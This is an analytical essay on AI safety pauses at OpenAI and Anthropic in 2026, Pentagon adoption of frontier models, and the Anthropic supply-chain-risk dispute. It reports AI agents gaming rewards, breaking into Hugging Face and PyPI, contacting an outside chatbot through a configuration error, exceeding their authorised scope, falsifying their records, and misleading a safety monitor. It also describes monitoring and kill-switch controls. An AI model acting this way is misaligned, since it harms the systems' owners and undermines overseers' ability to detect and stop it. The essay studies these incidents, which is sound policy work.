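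Anthropic did later slow down without a large lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival, or just under a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese laboratory.

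Frontier companies also face financial pressure. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's August slowdown came as some investors were disappointed by its revenue growth, which lagged far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that skips this monitoring could use that computing power for training. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier to set a good example, because it draws other companies into the race. Governments and armed forces add to this commercial pressure.

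### The brakes and who held them

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work for safety reasons at least eight times in 2026.

| Month | Developer | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview, which it discarded | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Faulty environments were outpacing its checks |
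| July | OpenAI | Staff access to the model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| July and August | Anthropic | Hacking tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | The break-ins |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking skills of its coming Astra model |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent had reached an outside chatbot |
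| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Stronger security and alignment work |

In every case, the developer itself made the decision. The companies report no order from a government and no demand from a military customer.

Some safeguards worked better later in the year. In July, OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack. The company later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. In September, a monitor of this kind caught an agent that had used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot during training. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models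 cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company has since built a central switch called Control Room, which can halt any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. That figure does not include the time needed to notice a problem, and detection was the main weakness in July.

Stopping a release protects armed forces along with everyone else. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Pentagon's 30-day period begins at public release, so it never begins for a withheld model. OpenAI's decision was therefore a better filter than any later military delay, but it did not address the risks of using the model inside the company.

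Outsiders have little way to verify these pauses. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and that the company kept releasing products. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November. But it had already disclosed the delay to investors in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". Some Chinese internet users suggested that a safety pause could also disguise a training run that had gone badly.

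The companies say that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They also want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause had hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. Its position resembles the war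 of attrition in *Racing to Ruin*, in which firms keep going because they cannot see whether their rivals have stopped.

### Whether waiting filters out faulty models

Even if slow adoption cannot prevent a laboratory incident, it might keep the military from adopting a faulty model until someone has reported the fault. The table tests this by measuring the time from the public release of each model in the summer's break-ins to the first public report linking it to an attack on real systems.

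| Model | Release | First public report | Gap | Could the Pentagon have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | September | More than six months | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before Mythos 5 | 30 July | More than 51 days | Doubtful |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 30 July | 51 days | Doubtful |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably June | 21 July | Probably 21 to 50 days | Yes, in principle |
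| OpenAI's research model | Never | 21 July | None | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Never | 30 July | None | No |

OpenAI had a Pentagon contract, so GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case in which the 30-day rule could have applied. On 21 July, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the model's role. METR had published a test of the model in June, and the estimate in the table is based on that. Depending on the exact release date, the Pentagon might have heard about the fault anywhere from just before its deadline to three weeks after it.

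The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk in late February, after the release of Opus 4.6 but before Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Claude remained in use during the war with Iran, but the department was probably not adopting new Claude models under the rule. If it had deployed Mythos 5 on the thirtieth day, 9 July, officers would have been using it for three weeks before Anthropic disclosed the PyPI attack. With a 60-day wait, the department would have heard about the Mythos 5 incident before deployment, and probably the GPT-5.6 Sol incident too. That wait would have been far too short for the Opus 4.6 incident, though it involved an early version and the released model may have behaved better.

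About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that no customer could buy, so a waiting period before adoption could not have affected them.

Searching test records can also reveal incidents sooner than waiting for news of them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. It normally runs tests of this kind before a release, so the evidence about Mythos 5 probably existed before 9 June. The 51 days passed mainly because nobody had looked for it. A military buyer could therefore learn more by requiring a developer to search its test records and report any serious incident before delivery than by waiting two months. The search could miss incidents, as Anthropic's missed the Opus 4.6 case, but a buyer could ask for it without lengthening the 30 days much.

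A buyer who waited could also have had a better model, though the wait starts again with every release. By 9 November, five months after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had reached version 5.2, and in the company's simulation, version 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm.

The value of the filter also depends on the work. Anthropic thinks that these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards in its released products would add protection. An officer drafting a memo therefore had little to fear from the summer's faults. A cyber unit would face more risk because it might need a model with those safeguards reduced. Some of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Waiting for reports from the laboratories makes most sense for military cyber work.

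### How much the incidents prove

The harm so far has arguably been small. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products, and its agents took only limited private data from Hugging Face. The malicious PyPI package was available for about an hour. The models had instructions to hack something, and in the most serious cases their developers had removed the normal safeguards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, although they show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

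The models' behaviour was also less dangerous than what people fear most. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had aims beyond its assigned task or tried to escape oversight. A catastrophic loss of control would require a model to pursue an aim that lasted beyond one task, keep itself running outside its developer's systems and resist attempts to stop it. No model in these records did all of that, so the catastrophic danger remains an inference from smaller failures.

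OpenAI's follow-up tests also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without first aligning it. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software that surround its public product. On this view, the company had effective controls but did not use them in its own tests, a management failure that is relatively easy to correct.

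Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is less reassured. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. How the agents worked supports her concern more than the damage they did. They divided labour without being told to, some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group, and they learned to falsify parts of their records. In the Anthropic case, one model's biased reasoning misled a monitor meant to catch it. Each of these behaviours would make a model with worse aims harder to stop. The damage was also small partly by luck, because the agents were looking for clues about a test and had enough access at Hugging Face to do much more.

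If the sceptics are right, slow military adoption would remove a larger share of the total risk. In the earlier ten-year calculation, a three-year delay reduced the total by about a tenth. If the laboratory danger were 0.2 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the same delay would reduce the total from 10 points to 7, or by almost a third. These numbers are also invented, but someone who regards the laboratory incidents as minor has more reason to worry about military use of AI and to value a delay that armed forces use for testing.

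## Whether military demand drives the race between laboratories

Slow adoption by armed forces can ease the race between AI laboratories only if armed forces help drive it. They could do so directly, by paying for better models, or indirectly, if a government pushes its laboratories forward because it fears a rival state will turn AI into military power. Company accounts show fairly clearly that military customers matter little, but the effect of this fear is harder to measure.

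### The Pentagon as a customer

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is the easiest of the four to check because it published detailed accounts to prepare for selling shares to the public. Its revenue figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and those for the third quarter come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

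| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole of 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| Annual pace in February 2026 | About $14 billion | 1.4% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 0.6% |
| Annual pace, July to September 2026 | About $68 billion | 0.3% |

These shares assume that the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in the period shown, but it probably spent much less. Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. If that was true of 2025, all agencies together paid the company less than $46 million that year, under a quarter of the Pentagon ceiling. The figure may leave out some military use, because Claude reached Maven through Palantir rather than a direct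 sale.

Ordinary business affects Anthropic's revenue far more than military demand does. Its sales rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, 27 times the ceiling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced that rise by about $600 million, three times the ceiling. By the end of September, around 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year. A manager deciding whether to test the next model for another month has to consider those customers first.

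In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's core plan as using AI to speed up its own AI research. In his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to rival companies if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

The Pentagon matters even less to Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It could matter more to xAI, a smaller company. But the four contracts together come to $800 million at most, while Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. Military contracts on this scale cannot be funding the race.

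Pentagon contracts could grow, but to supply a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, the Pentagon would have to pay the company about $6.8 billion a year, 34 times the 2025 ceiling. A laboratory may also want a defence contract for reasons other than money, such as access to officials who can make its work easier or harder. Officials made things much harder for Anthropic in February 2026.

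### Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 27 February, it argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It added that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission.

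That day Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic maintains that the designation applies only when a customer uses Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Under that reading, a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force could still use Claude in its civilian business.

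Two courts have reached different results under different laws. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

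On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

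The September ruling could affect how laboratories build their models. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude, and laboratories use much the same method to train models to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, told the court in October that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. They served in administrations of both parties, though several of the best known, including Haines, held office under Democratic presidents.

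OpenAI's experience makes the threat look less general. In principles published on 8 July, OpenAI said its contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits close to those over which it broke with Anthropic. Perhaps officials object less to a contract clause than to a refusal trained into the model, since they can enforce or renegotiate the clause. The former officials offer another explanation, that the designation was political.

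### Whether Anthropic slowed down

The dispute is something like a natural experiment, because Anthropic suddenly lost its military customer while its competitors kept theirs. If military demand mattered much to the pace of frontier development, Anthropic should have slowed.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Not given |
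| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the first full quarter after the designation. Growth slowed over the summer, probably for commercial reasons. Thezvi blames customers' dislike of several Claude models, their unease about how the Fable models retain data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The earlier pace would have been hard to repeat in any case.

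Anthropic also kept releasing models until November, and it cited security and alignment when it postponed pretraining its next one. It still attracted investors, raising $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news article. That is about 400 times the ceiling of the lost contract.

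The Pentagon did not buy less AI after its break with Anthropic. On 1 May it went from one supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks, so the demand moved to Anthropic's competitors. The episode therefore shows only what happens when one laboratory loses a small customer. Nobody has observed what happens when military demand weakens for all laboratories at once, as it would if the military adopted AI slowly.

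The Pentagon also stopped using Anthropic's models gradually. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was still unfinished. Other parts of the government remained possible customers, because the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from all federal work.

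Another government measure complicates the figures. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions. Revenue lost in those weeks had nothing to do with military purchasing. Publicity around the dispute could also have won customers who admired the refusal and frightened off others.

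Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though a company in a lawsuit has a reason to choose a high estimate. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. If the claim is even roughly right, being called a security risk cost the company many times more than the Pentagon could have paid it under the contract.

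Governments therefore have more influence over laboratories through official labels and export rules than through what their armed forces buy. The Commerce Department took two models off the market worldwide, which a military could not do by delaying its purchases. But the order applied to exports and did not restrict the company's training runs.

### Military rivalry as an argument for speed

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the AI Race*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, new AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan's stated aim was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". In December 2025, Trump also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An administration that cared only about economic growth might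 have done most of this, so the military motive is hard to isolate. It is clearer in the Pentagon's own strategy, which uses the slogan "speed wins".

Critics of the administration also cite the rivalry with China in arguing against it. The former officials who supported Anthropic warned the court that excluding the company could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China. They pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it is committed to working with free societies against the danger of high-tech surveillance states. In November, Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives and was deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, urged caution about what American negotiators share in any AI talks with China.

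People invoke China to oppose regulation, to defend a supplier with strict limits, and to recommend guarded diplomacy. Because the argument is used to support such different positions, it is weak evidence of what motivates a laboratory. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it attached a condition about its lead over a competitor, and its nearest competitors are American.

Slow adoption could weaken the versions of the argument from rivalry that rest on the weapons and software armed forces already use. For example, evidence that Chinese units use very little AI should count against an official's claim that they are ahead in using it. But American officials already make that claim with little public evidence about Chinese units, so more evidence might not change much.

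Other versions rest on the expectation that the country that first builds AI far beyond human ability will dominate the others, whatever its forces are using today. If the Chinese government believes this, slow American adoption would do little to lower its enmity, in the race models' sense.

Cyber operations fall between the two, because a new model is close to being a usable cyber weapon as soon as a laboratory finishes it. Partners in Anthropic's pilot programme for its Mythos models reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to the Hong Kong news report *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said that a single analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, which would previously have taken a larger team months. These are the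 companies' own numbers, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

An AI model that can find security holes in its user's own network can also find them in a rival's. A foreign government can therefore reasonably treat the release of such a model as a military event, even if the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI for everything else. To the extent that rivalry between states now depends on cyber capability, what laboratories release affects that rivalry more than what armed forces adopt.

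### Whether rivalry lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race has already lowered the standards for military AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They compare this with nuclear engineering in the Cold War, when the United States developed its methods for judging dangerous technology during a real arms race.

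The central figure is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate how often a system will fail and how many people it will kill, and society, through elected representatives and regulators, should then decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought equivalent to the risks people accept in everyday life, and a far lower target for designers.

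Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide that it is acceptable, and point to China when anyone asks why. Terms from safety engineering become weaker in the process. A safety case, for example, is supposed to be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, which is much stronger than a general assurance that a model passed its developer's tests. By Starr's method, Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" would need a stated limit, and someone accountable to the public would have to approve it.

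They also reject the common practice of setting the limit by asking whether the AI does better than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Horowitz's advice to ask what did the job before, and how well, is close to this test. Suppose a tired officer and a program each misread one radar track in a thousand. The officer's mistakes are scattered across shifts and crews, but the program might make the same mistake in every battery on the same night, because every battery runs the same software. Equal averages would hide that difference. Still, a commander who must choose between them tonight can hardly ignore which one errs more often.

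The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than its proponents suggest. Starr's thresholds were for power stations, while no public body weighed the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The caution applied to generating electricity did not extend to building a weapon. This supports the concern about military rivalry but weakens the claim that the Cold War shows how to be careful in an arms race.

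Their evidence is also stronger on how people justify lower thresholds than on what laboratories do, and it does not establish that any laboratory cut a test short because of China. They dismiss catastrophic dangers from AI as speculative, in a paper written before the break-ins of 2026. Their most useful point about adoption is that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, and vice versa. A military that adopts AI slowly and enforces strict standards could therefore influence how other buyers judge AI systems, but one that waives its standards would set a bad example however slowly it adopted AI.

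Some argue that haste could help China by creating weaknesses it can exploit. So someone who sincerely fears a rival has a reason to want longer tests, though this reason appears less often in official strategies.

### What a government learns by using the models

Military demand might also make development safer. A government that relies on frontier models needs people who can test them, and those people may find faults that a laboratory missed. An army that makes little use of these models has less reason to hire such testers.

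An executive order of 2 June 2026 is the best American evidence that officials are moving in this direction. The law firm McDermott sees it as a notable change for an administration that had mostly tried to cut regulation. The order invites developers to give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing system.

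NSA testing under the order is better timed than the Pentagon's own. Military testers normally begin after a model's release, when the 30-day deadline is already running. The NSA could find a fault while the developer still had time to correct it before selling the model. If the NSA passed its findings to the Pentagon's buyers, they might have about 60 days of evidence instead of 30.

But the classified tests measure how well a model can attack computers, and the summer's incidents had a different cause. Everyone knew that Mythos 5 could hack, but its dangerous fault was that it explained away signs that its target was real. A benchmark of cyber skill would probably have given it a high score and missed that fault. The agencies could add tests of judgment, ideally ones in which the permitted route fails and the forbidden one is open. Even then, they would receive the model only after the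 laboratory had trained it and very likely begun to use it.

Military use also seems unlikely to be why the government wants these tests. The order is mainly about cyber defence, and two of the three agencies in charge of the tests are civilian. The UK AI Security Institute caught American models misbehaving in its tests without supplying them to soldiers. OpenAI also supports federal testing, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another civilian body. A government can evidently learn a good deal about a model's faults by getting early access and paying skilled testers, even if its armed forces delay adopting it.

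Some problems appear only when a model is in use, such as the difficulty of replacing it, which the Pentagon's break with Anthropic exposed. The Pentagon expects to deploy a new model within 30 days of release, but it needed 108 days to move about two-thirds of its AI work to other models, and after 196 days classified work was still running on Claude. Replacing a frontier model apparently takes much longer than installing one because people build their routines, software and data connections around the model they use.

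That would matter a great deal if a model were being removed because of a serious fault. If a laboratory reported that a model in military use had been falsifying its records, officers might have to keep using it for months or drop it at once and lose the work that depended on it. The Pentagon could probably move faster in an emergency than it did in a contract dispute, particularly one that coincided with a war. With eight suppliers, it also has alternatives. Before relying on any model, a force could rehearse the switch by turning the model off for a week during an exercise and recording what stops working.

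The Pentagon's replacements for Claude include frontier models tuned for military use. Additional training can change how a model behaves, so a developer's safety tests on the public version may not hold for the military one. The military version needs its own tests, and the order's provision for access to new models before release might not cover that version.

Using AI can also make a government more eager for it. A model's benefits appear every day in finished reports and repaired software, while a rare, serious error may not appear for months, so officials who learn from use will tend to understand a model's abilities before its faults. The Pentagon spent most of 2026 removing Claude from its systems, but according to the former officials, it was still interested in Mythos.
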